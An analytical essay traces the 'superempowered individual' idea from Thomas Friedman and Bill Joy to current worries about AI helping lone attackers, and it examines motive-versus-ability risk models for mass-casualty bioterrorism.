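# The "superempowered individual": the idea that technology lets one person cause mass destruction, from Bill Joy to AI misuse

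## Motive, ability and the argument about single attackers

A superempowered individual is a person whom technology enables to do harm or good on a scale once possible only for states. The term comes from Thomas Friedman, a columnist at The New York Times, who spelled it "super-empowered" and wrote about a "super-empowered angry man", a figure that several war theorists took up in the 2000s. Bill Joy, a computer scientist, published a related warning in 2000 about knowledge as a weapon. These writers feared that one person with a grievance would become able to kill on the scale of a war, which used to take an army or a government. The same fear now shapes how AI companies and legislators think about misuse, above all the possibility that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a biological weapon.

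Stated in full, the argument runs like this:

1. To kill a very large number of people, an attacker needs both the motive and the ability.
2. Some people have the motive.
3. Very few people have ever had the ability.
4. Technology is making the ability common.
5. So sooner or later somebody will have both, and an attack becomes likely.

Motive means what an attacker wants, including how many people to kill and how. Ability covers the knowledge, skill, materials and money that an attack needs. A mass-casualty attack is one meant to kill very many people, but sources set very different thresholds. California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a study for the research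 organisation GovAI, counts only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people.

The argument does not require murderous people to be common. If one person in ten million wants to kill as many others as possible, a world of eight billion has about 800 such people, and premise 4 implies that some of them will get the means to do it.

The focus on individuals also has a formal basis. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a chain of independent steps, all of which the attacker must complete, in a world where a few actors are very powerful and most are weak. When the chain is long, the likeliest culprit is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous, because a modest chance of failure at each step compounds. As the chain gets shorter, the likeliest culprit quickly becomes a weak actor. But Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director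 of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, complain that the field is "overly focused" on a lone virus terrorist and neglects states and organised groups, in a passage Al Mauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*.

### Capability times intent

Premise 1 comes from military intelligence. The political scientist J. David Singer put it into print in 1958, in a paper called "Threat Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma", as a formula:

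Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

The idea predates Singer. Vandepeer's doctoral thesis on intelligence analysis, *Rethinking Threat* (2011), found that British and American agencies assessed the Soviet Union under the headings "intentions" and "capabilities" in the late 1940s, and traced the pairing to a 1936 manual on combat intelligence. The agencies used the headings to organize their assessments and generally did not assign numbers to them. Multiplying the two adds the claim that, in the words of the intelligence scholar Richard Betts, whom Vandepeer quotes, "if either one is zero, the threat is zero."

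Removing either capability or intent therefore removes a threat. Singer was writing about disarmament and wanted to hand weapons over to the United Nations, which would have cut capability. Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* points out that the Cold War threat ended because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell.

Intent was harder to estimate than capability even when the threat was a single government with a long public record. Vandepeer cites a comparison of early Cold War assessments in which American and British analysts agreed on the Soviet Union's capabilities but disagreed about its intentions. The Americans reasoned from communist ideology, while the British relied largely on Soviet conduct.

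Agencies later applied the formula to terrorists with little change. Vandepeer tested it against the attacks of September 2001, the Bali bombings of 2002 and the London bombings of 2005, and judged it too simple for such adversaries. Other writers have added terms. The handbook chapter *Terrorist Threat Analysis* (2009) multiplies capability and intent by "authority", meaning an adversary's authority to engage a given target in a given way.

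An extra term does not help much with the lone attacker, because analysts have no identified person to assess. They can ask what Moscow or al-Qaeda intends, but with an unknown person among a billion, they can only ask how many such people there are. Intent then becomes a share of a population rather than a judgement about an adversary, and estimating it requires different evidence.

### Four assumptions about motive

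The premise that some people have the motive is easy to accept, but the conclusion follows only if four more things are true of those people.

The supply assumption is that in any large population somebody wants to kill as many people as possible. It supports premise 2. It is a stronger assumption than that every country has murderers, because somebody who wants to kill a spouse or a dozen former colleagues does not count.

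The argument also assumes that those people would switch to a deadlier weapon if it became easy to get. This switching assumption supports premise 3, which is meant to explain why the catastrophe has not happened yet. Attempts at mass killing by disease have been very rare, perhaps because would-be killers lacked the ability, or perhaps because they did not want to kill in that way. Spreading the ability would make much difference only if lack of ability was what stopped them. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to "technological limitations". It also makes the supply assumption, holding that large numbers of people and groups would be motivated to cause catastrophe if the technology were widely available. Righetti reports that technical difficulty is the most common explanation in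 the biosecurity field. That explanation may well be correct, but the rarity of attacks alone cannot establish it, since attacks would also be rare if would-be killers did not want to use disease.

Premise 4 depends on the persistence assumption, that such people would carry a long technical project through to the end. Someone with access to a method must still work for months before they can use it. Righetti drew on a survey of biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). Their median answers implied that, among attackers with only a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, about 85% of the expected successes would come from those who persisted for six months or more. Righetti assumed equal persistence at every level of training, but allowed that trained people might try more often because they have better reason to expect success.

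Step 5 then combines a fact about present motives with a forecast of future ability. This requires the fixed-motive assumption, that the number of such people and their aims do not change as technology, policing or fashion change. Writers seldom state this assumption. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), an assessment of a biological AI model under European Union law, divides an attack into seven steps, beginning with the intention to carry one out, and judges that the model could make four of them easier. All four are technical, and intention is left unchanged. In reality, the intention to attack could become more or less common. A much-publicised weapon may attract imitators, and a person who would never have considered a two-year project may consider a two-week one. Violent people may also come to favour something else.

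### The arithmetic

Written as a product, the argument looks like this:

Expected attacks per year = people with access × share who want mass death × share who choose this weapon × share who persist × chance of success

Each share applies only to the people who remain after the previous factor. The second share is the proportion who come to want mass death in a given year, so that the calculation doesn't count the same people again each year. "Attacks" means successful attacks.

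If attacks occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of none in T years is exp(−rate × T), where exp is the exponential function. The chance of at least one is therefore 1 − exp(−rate × T). The figures below are invented only to show how the product behaves.

| Factor | First run | Second run | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with access | 1 billion | 1 billion | ability |
| Share who want mass death | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | motive |
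| Share who choose this weapon | 5% | 0.5% | motive |
| Share who persist | 10% | 1% | motive |
| Chance of success | 10% | 10% | ability |
| Expected attacks per year | 0.05 | 0.0005 | |
| Chance of at least one in ten years | about 39% | about 0.5% | |

In the first run, a billion people with access include 100 who want mass death. Five of them choose this weapon, one every two years sees the project through, and an attack succeeds about once in twenty years. The second run cuts both the share who choose the weapon and the share who persist by a factor of ten, so the interval between successful attacks grows to 2,000 years. The attackers' ability and access to the technology are the same in both runs. Three of the five factors concern motive, and nothing in the example makes 5% a better guess than 0.5% for the share who choose the weapon.

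New technology acts most directly on the first factor and the last. It can also raise the share who persist, by shortening the work.

Published models factor the same product in other ways. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses E, the number of people or states able to end civilisation, and P, the yearly chance that any one of them does so. Civilisation then survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ey), which for small P is almost the same as the exponential formula with a rate of E × P. Sotos uses authorship counts to gauge E. Up to about 180,000 people wrote five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, which gives a rough idea of how many could exploit a dangerous technique if one appeared. There is no comparable data behind P, a single constant that is the same for everybody and covers hatred, folly, mental illness and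 accident.

The results depend heavily on that constant. With 10,000 able people and a P of one in ten million, the risk reaches 1% in about ten years. With a million able people, P would have to be below one in a billion to keep the risk that low, which Sotos calls "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature". He may be right, but this is his opinion about motive, not a result of the model. An earlier model by Joshua Cooper, as Sotos describes it, gave each of 10 billion people a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a lethal agent. Taken at face value, those numbers imply a thousand releases a year.

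Sotos also mentions people who learn the skill in order to use it. Their P is 1, so a single constant handles this case badly. Motive and ability are then not independent, and a link between them in either direction changes the answer. The argument of a 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, depends on such a link.

The closest published match to the five-factor product is Righetti's model of epidemics started by one to five people. It covers three groups: about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and 200 million others. For each group, Righetti estimates how many could do the technical work, how many of those could also overcome the practical obstacles, and how many would try in a given year. The estimated yearly rates of trying are 0.3 per million in the first group, 0.03 in the second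 and 0.01 in the third. Assuming a 20% chance that an attack leads to an epidemic, Righetti estimates the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%.

If AI systems could coach people well in both the laboratory work and the planning, Righetti's central estimate rises to about 1% a year. Eleven outside reviewers gave somewhat lower estimates, with medians of 0.1% without such AI and 0.6% with it. Most of the increase comes from greater ability, but Righetti also assumes that people in the two less-trained groups would try twice as often, which drops the assumption of fixed motive. Without that doubling, the risk in the AI scenario would be roughly two-fifths lower, based on the model's rounded figures.

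Anterola and colleagues were more cautious. Their formula multiplies attacks per year by the chance of success and the harm per attack. They give no value for biological attacks per year because the historical rate of sophisticated ones is effectively zero. Computer crime is easier to estimate because analysts have incidents to count. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the number of actors and the number of attempts each makes per year, and says that AI help with planning could raise either.

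For mass killing, then, the motive factors rest on judgement, and the evidence that could inform the judgement is mostly historical. In order of date, the main cases are:

- 1995: Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, releases nerve agent in the Tokyo subway.
- 2000: Bill Joy publishes the warning about knowledge as a weapon.
- 2001–2002: Friedman writes about the super-empowered angry man after the September 11 attacks, and letters containing anthrax kill five people in the United States. The war theorists follow later in the decade.
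- 2003: the astronomer Martin Rees forecasts a catastrophe from bioterror or "bioerror", a biological accident with the effect of an attack. The forecast becomes the subject of a bet.
- 2019: the philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes an essay on a "vulnerable world" and the few who would destroy it.
- From 2023: AI companies and governments write rules and tests around the unskilled attacker.
- From 2025: investigators find that people who carried out attacks had consulted AI systems.
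- 2026: Amodei's essay on motive and ability appears, and Friedman returns to the subject in an April column.

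## Bill Joy's warning of 2000 about knowledge as a weapon

Bill Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems when Wired published his essay *Why the future doesn't need us* in April 2000. He had been the main designer of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and had helped develop the Java programming language, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. Joy (2000) dates his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil argue in a hotel bar that people would become robots or fuse with them. Much of the essay is about that prospect. A shorter part deals with single attackers, and starts from a comparison with twentieth-century weapons.

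Building a nuclear weapon required, at least for a time, raw materials that were effectively unavailable and information that governments guarded closely. Biological and chemical weapons tended to need large programmes. Joy thought that genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics would need no large facilities or rare materials, and that "knowledge alone" would enable people to use them. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, whereas government laboratories had developed the older weapons. The products of all three fields could also copy themselves. Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and saw in it "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

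Joy's phrase "knowledge alone" was a forecast. He conceded to Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy* (2000) that biologists still had to do laboratory experiments, but said that as biology became computational, the barrier to making things would get very low and finally disappear. In Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), he put this 20 or 30 years away, "probably sooner", when everybody would own a computer powerful enough to manufacture whatever they could design. His premise therefore depends on computers becoming able to manufacture things as well as design them. Righetti's 2025 model of bioterrorism still includes practical obstacles separately from technical skill, which suggests that this has not happened yet.

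### Why self-replication carries the argument

Joy's warning of mass destruction depends on weapons that can copy themselves, because cheap weapons alone would not be enough. Millions of people own knives, but doing twice the damage with one takes roughly twice the work, and a bomb explodes only once. When a weapon copies itself, the damage no longer depends on how much the attacker makes. If an attacker makes one copy and the number doubles every day with nothing to stop it, there are about a billion copies after thirty days.

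Joy's argument depends on two kinds of copying. The first is the copying of ideas, which gives more people access to a weapon. Ideas spread easily because, as Joy points out, nobody has to mine or refine them like uranium. The second is the weapon's ability to copy itself, which increases the harm from each successful attack. Self-replicating weapons would stay with governments if the knowledge behind them didn't spread. The spread of knowledge alone would produce more attackers but not necessarily bigger attacks.

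Joy told Salon that the new technologies differed from nuclear technology in at least seven ways, including that they amplify what one person can do and that nobody can call back a released organism. As an example of amplification, he cited the attack on large websites in February 2000, in which one person "probably brought down the Web". He was exaggerating, since the sites recovered. In his essay he was more careful, and described runaway copying on computer networks as a nuisance compared with runaway copying in the physical world.

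The damage the physical version could do depends on what stops it. Joy told Walker that a self-replicating creation would spread "until it reaches some sort of limit". The essay doesn't estimate that limit, although it quotes the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler's warning that artificial bacteria could reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Critics attacked the lack of an estimate.

### Why Joy rejected shields and proposed relinquishment

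Joy considered defences against these technologies and dismissed them. Drexler had proposed an active shield made of nanomachines, which would work like an immune system for the biosphere. Joy objected that such a shield could attack the biosphere, as an immune system can attack its own body. He expected shields against engineered organisms and robots to have similar side effects, and thought they would come too late. He also told Walker that a defender has to stop every virus, including unknown ones.

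This is a good argument against relying on perfect defence but a weak one against partial defence, because a vaccine that prevents nine deaths in ten is still worth having. Defence has to be perfect only if a single failure would cause extinction, which Joy did have in mind.

Joy later changed his position. In October 2005 he and Kurzweil wrote an article in The New York Times in response to the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil, Joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication* reports that they asked for limits on such publications and for "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against biological viruses. In his February 2006 TED talk, *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, Joy called for "sensible defense" because no limit on access would stop "a crazy person". His venture-capital firm had just raised $200 million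 for work on pandemics and biodefence.

In 2000, though, his remedy was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without preconditions, followed by the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. On Joy's account, the Americans realised that these weapons took an enormous effort to create but that others, including terrorists, could then duplicate them easily. This reasoning suits his problem well, because weaker actors have nothing to copy if stronger ones never develop the technology.

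The Biological Weapons Convention is a less encouraging model than Joy suggested. He wrote that relinquishment would need verification like that for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale". The convention has no inspection system, and negotiations to create one collapsed in 2001. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. Joy also wanted to go further than the convention, which prohibits weapons, by restricting research with large commercial and medical uses. He admitted that the new fields do not divide clearly into civilian and military work.

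His more concrete proposals were milder. Joy (2000), in *Gare aux robots cinglés*, an article for the French newspaper Libération, asked for:

- a Hippocratic oath for scientists and engineers
- a public debate to assess the new technologies
- compulsory insurance for companies that use dangerous techniques
- secure laboratories under international control for work on diseases such as smallpox
- a ban on unrestricted nanotechnology.

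By December 2003 Joy had written two manuscripts of a follow-up book, the second about remedies. He said in an interview that he was holding the book back because he was not satisfied with its prescriptions (Reiss, 2003, *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*).

Nearly all of these measures limit people's ability to cause mass destruction. This may be why Joy wrote so little about motive, since it hardly matters who would use a weapon that nobody can get. But the measures also mean giving up research that might cure diseases. That is much easier to justify if a thousand people are waiting to misuse the research than if there may be none, so the number of would-be attackers matters more than Joy acknowledges.

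### The mathematician and the biologist

Joy assumed that attackers would exist. In the Libération article he warned of a powerful technique open to everyone, "même aux cinglés, qui existent forcément" (even to lunatics, who are bound to exist). He didn't describe these people in more detail elsewhere. He spoke of "crazy people" to Salon, and his 2006 TED talk mentions only a "crazy person" whom no limit would stop.

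Joy was inconsistent about whether attackers were the main danger. He told Walker that he worried less about a "James Bond megalomaniac" than about a normal business venture with a disastrous and unforeseen outcome. He told Salon the same year, "I'm not worried about the commercial companies," and again named crazy people as his concern. Relinquishment would guard against both accidents and attacks, so he could recommend it without deciding which was more likely.

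The essay discusses two attackers. One is Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, a former mathematician whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. The essay quotes a long passage by him about people drifting into dependence on machines, and names him only afterward. Joy had found the passage in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which doesn't identify Kaczynski as its author until the next page. Joy saw some merit in the passage, although he considered the bombings murderous and criminally insane, and one of them had gravely injured his friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist.

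The other attacker is a fictional molecular biologist in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, who goes insane after his family is murdered and takes revenge by releasing a contagious disease. Joy connects the two men in an aside, writing, "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist."

The aside is a thought experiment that changes Kaczynski's ability but not his motive. It rests on the switching assumption, in this case that a man who sent bombs would have released a plague if he had known how. This is somewhat plausible. Kaczynski rejected industrial society as a whole, and a grievance that broad could cover a great many victims. He was persistent, and he tried to kill on a larger scale at least once, in 1979, when his bomb on an airliner failed to bring the plane down.

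Other evidence suggests the opposite. Most of Kaczynski's bombs were aimed at particular people or places, and in 1995 he wrote to The New York Times that he was glad the airliner bomb had failed, because innocent people would probably have been on board. He also wanted people to read his manifesto, and a plague would have been a poor way to win readers. The New York Times and The Washington Post jointly published it under duress, hoping to stop the killing.

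It is also unclear whether Kaczynski would have been the same man with a biology degree. Years of laboratory work might have changed his views, or his views might have kept him out of laboratories. The argument in Dario Amodei's 2026 essay, which discusses Joy's, depends on this kind of link between training and motive. It would be hard to estimate from this one case how many bombers would switch to spreading disease.

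Herbert's biologist reaches the same point in a different order, acquiring the skill first and the motive later, through a misfortune that could happen to anybody. This is in some ways the more troubling case, because checks on people entering the profession would not catch him. It also implies that the danger grows with the number of trained biologists. How fast it grows depends on how often bereaved experts decide to take revenge on strangers, which cannot be learned from a novel. Bereavement is common, but revenge on that scale is extremely rare.

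Revenge remained the main motive Joy had in mind. *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000), the text of a 1999 talk that was the first version of the Wired essay, cites the "vengeful" use of genetics in the film *Twelve Monkeys*. In 2006 he told Huang, in *How much do we need to know?*, that technology was now reaching individuals, "some with revenge on their minds". He gave the attacks of September 11, 2001 as a warning, though an organisation carried them out.

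Neither Kaczynski nor Herbert's biologist fits the supply assumption exactly, because neither simply wants to kill as many people as possible. The biologist's plague kills "widely but selectively". Joy partly addresses this mismatch elsewhere in the essay, where he notes that "you need not be suicidal" to release a destructive nanotechnological device, since its maker could confine it to one region or to a genetically distinct group. Such a weapon would appeal to people who hate an enemy and want to survive, and there are surely more of them than people who want everyone dead.

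However, this remark doesn't fit well with the rest of Joy's argument. The catastrophes he describes are so large because the copying is uncontrollable, whereas a selective weapon has to stay under control. A weapon that spreads by itself but reliably stops where its maker wants is presumably harder to make than one that just spreads, so lone attackers would probably be the last to get it.

### Two replies

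*Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) is the best-known reply to Joy, written by John Seely Brown of the research centre Xerox PARC and the writer Paul Duguid. They accuse Joy of tunnel vision, meaning that he projects a technology's path without looking at the society around it. They give good examples of predictions that failed. In 1940 a physicist at Caltech predicted household uranium power and family nuclear rockets. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, but only about 100 were running when Brown and Duguid wrote. They also compare Joy with the economist Thomas Malthus, whose reasoning implied that population would grow 256-fold by 2000, when it actually grew about six-fold.

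Failed forecasts are a reason to doubt Joy's timing, but Brown and Duguid's point about replication shows which step of his argument is wrong. An organism or a machine can copy itself only in a suitable environment, and people can alter that environment through sanitation, quarantine or disconnecting a computer. Artificial replicators would be fragile at first and would depend on special conditions that their makers provide. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently also destroys its means of spreading.

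This argument is persuasive for nanomachines. Tihamer Toth-Fejel, an engineer who had worried about runaway nanomachines since the 1980s, made a similar point from experience in *Why the future needs Bill Joy* (2000). He recalled that people who tried to design such machines found it harder than they had feared, and that nobody had built a self-replicating machine in the half century since John von Neumann described one.

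The argument is much less persuasive for disease, because the suitable environment is the human population. Smallpox killed roughly three in ten people it infected and still persisted for centuries. COVID-19 spread around the world despite public health agencies, and killed millions of people even though vaccines arrived within a year. Brown and Duguid mainly dispute the risk of extinction, and they accept that people may do "savage things to one another" with these technologies. A reader can therefore agree with almost everything they write and still worry about a million deaths.

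They also say little about the lone attacker. They expect laboratories to be safe partly because scientists constantly watch each other's work. That would help against Herbert's biologist if he stayed at work among colleagues, but not against somebody working alone. Kaczynski appears only in an endnote, as an example of how people who cut themselves off from others can be a significant threat, "though hardly to society as a whole". That was true of Kaczynski with bombs, but Joy claimed that technology would make it false. Who is right depends on whether dangerous work still requires a laboratory and colleagues, and so far it mostly does.

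Kurzweil (2000) accepts more of Joy's case. In *Promise and Peril*, he agrees that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb, but he objects to Joy's remedy. He argues that nanotechnology comes from a trend towards smaller components across all of engineering, so there is no single project to stop, and that a broad ban would push the work underground and leave terrorists with "a monopoly on deadly expertise". He prefers "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can replicate in the natural environment.

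The warning about a monopoly assumes that an underground group could keep advancing a science without universities, suppliers or published research. Joy's account of biological weapons implies that it could not, because the difficult work on them needed a state. The record of Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, is relevant here. Kurzweil is more convincing about the harm a ban would do, because the same research produces treatments for cancer and AIDS. Joy's later proposals are close to fine-grained relinquishment.

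Kurzweil also offers the computer virus as a test case. It replicates, anyone with some skill can write one, and early observers feared that viruses would destroy the networks they spread through. By his estimate, the damage came to much less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers. He anticipates the objection that computer viruses do not kill people, and answers that this "only encourages more people to create and release them". His claim about motive contradicts the assumption that the same people would attack whatever the weapon. If Kurzweil is right, the number of people who write computer viruses is a poor guide to how many would release a lethal disease.

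The test only partly supports him. Users can restore a computer from a backup, and a defence that occasionally fails is good enough for machines. Joy told Reiss in 2003 that "we're just lucky" nobody had sent around a virus that erased people's disk drives, though one called CIH had done so in 1999. The American and British governments attributed the far more costly NotPetya attack, which wrecked data at companies around the world in 2017, to Russian military intelligence. So luck was not the only thing preventing destruction, and the attack that caused it on a large scale came from a state.

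### Joy's dates and the position in 2026

Joy gave dates for several of his forecasts. Most of these are in the Wired essay, but the one about home-made diseases comes from the Salon interview.

| Forecast | Joy's date | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular electronics matures and becomes very profitable | within the decade | Mainstream processors still use silicon transistors |
| The breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that build products molecule by molecule | within 20 years | Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler |
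| Individuals design diseases and make them on their own computers | within 20 or 30 years, "probably sooner" | Software helps with design, but production still takes laboratory work |
| Machines a million times as powerful as a personal computer of 2000, in quantity | by 2030 | Large data centres far exceed this, ordinary personal computers do not |
| An intelligent robot | possible by 2030 | AI systems converse, write software and prove new theorems, but no robot species reproduces itself |

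Joy was badly wrong about nanotechnology and much closer on machine intelligence, although the computing power for it came from silicon chips rather than the molecular electronics he expected.

His critics did worse on this point. They were right about self-replicating machines but wrong about machines that learn and talk. Brown and Duguid wrote that computer science was "almost as far as it ever was" from a machine with the language, learning ability and common sense of a five-year-old. They cited a conference in 2000 where robotics experts rated the possibility of robots displacing humans at zero on a scale of zero to five. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* doubted that a robotic world was possible "in our lifetimes, if at all".

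Of Joy's three self-replicating technologies, only genetics now gives a lone attacker a plausible way to kill on a huge scale. AI matters to that attacker chiefly as a source of the knowledge that Joy expected people to find on the internet. By 2006, Joy had narrowed his own concern in the same direction. He told Huang that he did not expect humanity to become extinct this century, "though we could make a pretty big mess", and he talked mostly about pandemics. He now feared individuals and small groups "super-empowered" by self-replicating technologies, a word Friedman had already made familiar.

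## Thomas Friedman's "super-empowered angry man" and the war theorists who took it up

Friedman introduced the idea of super-empowered individuals in *The Lexus and the Olive Tree* (1999), a book about globalisation published a year before Joy's essay. The idea belonged to a theory about how power had shifted since the Cold War, and mass killing was only a small part of that theory. In his 2002 essay *The Super-Story*, Friedman restated the theory to explain the September 11 attacks.

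### The three balances of power

In Friedman's account, people acted on the world through their governments during the Cold War, and the balance that mattered was between states. Globalisation kept that balance and added two more. One is between states and financial markets, because global investors can help bring down a government, as Friedman believes they did with President Suharto of Indonesia in 1998. The other is between states and individuals. Barriers to travel had fallen and computer networks had spread, so one person could contact people on other continents at almost no cost, transfer money, and get weapon designs that states used to control.

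Friedman described some super-empowered people as angry and others as "quite wonderful". His example of an angry one was Osama bin Laden. After al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa in 1998, the United States fired cruise missiles at bin Laden's bases as though he were a country. Friedman called this the first battle in history between a superpower and a super-empowered angry man. He counted 75 missiles at $1 million each, but gave the number as 66 in a 1999 speech quoted in *super-empowered*, a mailing-list message (Beckett, 2001).

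Friedman's example of a wonderful super-empowered individual was Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997 for the campaign to ban landmines. Nearly 120 governments endorsed the treaty, although Russia, China and the United States opposed it. Williams said she had used e-mail to organise a thousand citizens' groups on five continents.

Neither of them acted alone. Williams coordinated a thousand groups, and bin Laden led an organisation with money, training camps and the protection of the Taliban government. A commenter on Zenpundit's blog post *The Super Empowered Individual* pointed out that bin Laden bought or exploited other people's technology and inspired others to carry out his attacks, so he worked through a collective as much as anybody does. The network made it easier for both of them to find and direct collaborators. That did increase the power of individuals, but Joy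 feared a different change, in which an attacker needs no collaborators.

The difference affects motive as well as ability. Someone who depends on followers needs a goal they share, and it is hard to recruit people for indiscriminate killing. A lone attacker can pursue a goal that no one else shares.

### What the angry man wants

Friedman's account of motive changed several times. In *Unknown Killer Prowls Information Highway*, written in July 1996 before he had the term, he described a new kind of terrorist whom he called "Anonymous". He had in mind three recent events, the explosion of TWA Flight 800, the bombing of an American barracks in Saudi Arabia and the pipe bomb at the Atlanta Olympics. He thought that such violence now drowned out any political message. The bomb was crude, so the attacker's power came from worldwide news coverage.

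Later findings undermined this column. Investigators concluded that Flight 800 was an accident. American prosecutors charged members of Saudi Hezbollah, an organised group, with the barracks bombing. The Atlanta bomber, Eric Rudolph, did work alone, but he had a definite motive. Friedman had thought the motive hardly mattered, when in fact nobody yet knew it. Rudolph said in 2005 that he had wanted to shut down the Games and embarrass the American government for permitting abortion.

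Friedman came closest to the supply assumption in the 1999 speech that Beckett quotes. He said the court records showed clearly that Ramzi Yousef, who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, wanted only to blow up the two tallest buildings in America. Yousef certainly wanted a great many deaths, but he also wanted them to achieve something. His group had sent a letter to The New York Times, Friedman's own newspaper, demanding that the United States end its aid to Israel and stop interfering in the Middle East.

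After September 11, Friedman described the grievances of super-empowered angry people more fully. In a column of 13 September 2001, part of the work that won him the 2002 Pulitzer Prize for commentary, he wrote that many of them came from failing states. He said they resented American influence over their lives and American support for Israel, and blamed the United States for their own societies' failure to modernise. He added that many hated America's existence and not just its policies, which limits how much a change of policy could achieve.

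Friedman argued that Americans could never penetrate small terrorist groups built on family ties, but that the groups' own societies sometimes could, as the Palestinian Authority had when it jailed militants. So he wanted Washington to make governments such as Syria's choose between hosting terrorist groups and hosting an American embassy. He also wanted a respectful dialogue with Muslim leaders about why many of their people were falling behind.

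These measures work on motive and on the group, whereas nearly everything Joy proposed would have restricted ability. They assume somebody knows the attacker and has some influence over him. This assumption can partly hold even for lone attackers. Kaczynski lived alone in a cabin, but the FBI found him because his brother recognised the ideas in his published manifesto. An attacker with no message to publish would be harder to catch that way.

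In his column of 25 September 2001, Friedman made a short argument that matters more to the later debate than the three balances do. He described the hijackers as "evil, educated and suicidal", a combination he had never seen in a large group. He wrote that educated evil people tend to get others to kill themselves, and that suicidal ones tend not to be educated.

If this is right, the traits are not independent. Suppose one person in a thousand has the first trait, one in ten the second and one in a thousand the third. Multiplying these fractions gives one person in ten million with all three, but the true number is lower if the traits tend to exclude each other. Dario Amodei's 2026 essay relies on a similar link between education and motive.

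Friedman gave no data for his impression, and al-Qaeda had found a way around the problem. Its pilots included men who had studied at universities in Germany, while most of the hijackers who controlled the passengers had no more than a secondary education. Bin Laden, who had attended a university, stayed in Afghanistan. A lone attacker has to combine the traits that an organisation can divide among its members, so Friedman's observation is more reassuring about individuals than about groups. It also applies only to attacks in which the attacker dies. Somebody who releases a disease or a computer virus may expect to survive, and then needs only two of the three traits.

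### John Robb's war on the world

Writers on war soon borrowed the term. Fabius Maximus' *empowered individuals and super empowered ones* (2007), a post on a military-affairs blog, names John Robb and Thomas Barnett as the most notable of them, and objects that individuals have always been able to change history. Mark Safranski of Zenpundit tried to say what was new. His super-empowered individual can, alone, start a chain of failures across a country or the world. That person must understand how a complex system fits together, reach its critical points, have some force to use against them, and be willing to use it. Safranski called these people "one hit wonders", because the system would respond after the first attack and they could not coordinate with each other.

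In *Brave New War* (2007), Robb, an Air Force officer turned security consultant, argued that small groups could already wage war and that technology would keep lowering the number of people required. He expected this to end in "the ability of one man to declare war on the world and win". In *Open-source warfare*, a review of the book, Henley quotes Robb as predicting this "perhaps in as little as 20 years".

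Robb expected this man to disrupt systems such as power grids and fuel networks, not to use a plague. He thought that chemical and biological weapons were less destructive than their reputation suggested, and that small groups would find nuclear weapons harder to get than most assessments implied. By attacking a point that much of a network depends on, they could cause failures that cost far more than the attack. In his main example, a 2004 attack on an Iraqi oil pipeline cost about $2,000 and, in the passage Henley quotes, led to $50 million in lost exports. Robb put the return at 250,000 times the cost, but on those figures it is 25,000 times.

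In *New War and the Threat to Globalization*, Joyner (2007) interviewed Robb and asked why the United States had not seen many such attacks if they are so cheap. Robb replied that the invasion of Afghanistan had set al-Qaeda back for years, but most of his answer was about what al-Qaeda wanted. He argued that spectacular attacks bring diminishing returns, and that anything smaller than September 11 would have damaged the group's "brand". He added that al-Qaeda might already have achieved its aim of drawing the United States into a guerrilla war, and that it had easier targets in Iraq.

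This is a good answer, and it counts against the switching assumption. Robb describes people who could have carried out an easy, damaging attack but chose not to because it did not suit their purposes.

Most of the groups Robb discussed were not trying to end the world order. He told Joyner that they were gaining autonomy and wealth. They included transnational gangs such as Brazil's PCC, which grew from a prison gang into a large network in under a decade. A smuggling network needs ports, roads and a way to move money, so it has good reason to stop well short of a war on the world. Al-Qaeda's aims were religious, but Robb considered it only part of the conflict.

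Robb's remedy was resilience, meaning local, decentralised systems that keep working when something else fails. He recommended it against pandemics and oil shortages as well as attacks. Because resilience helps against any attacker, Robb had little need to decide who the lone attacker would be or what that person would want.

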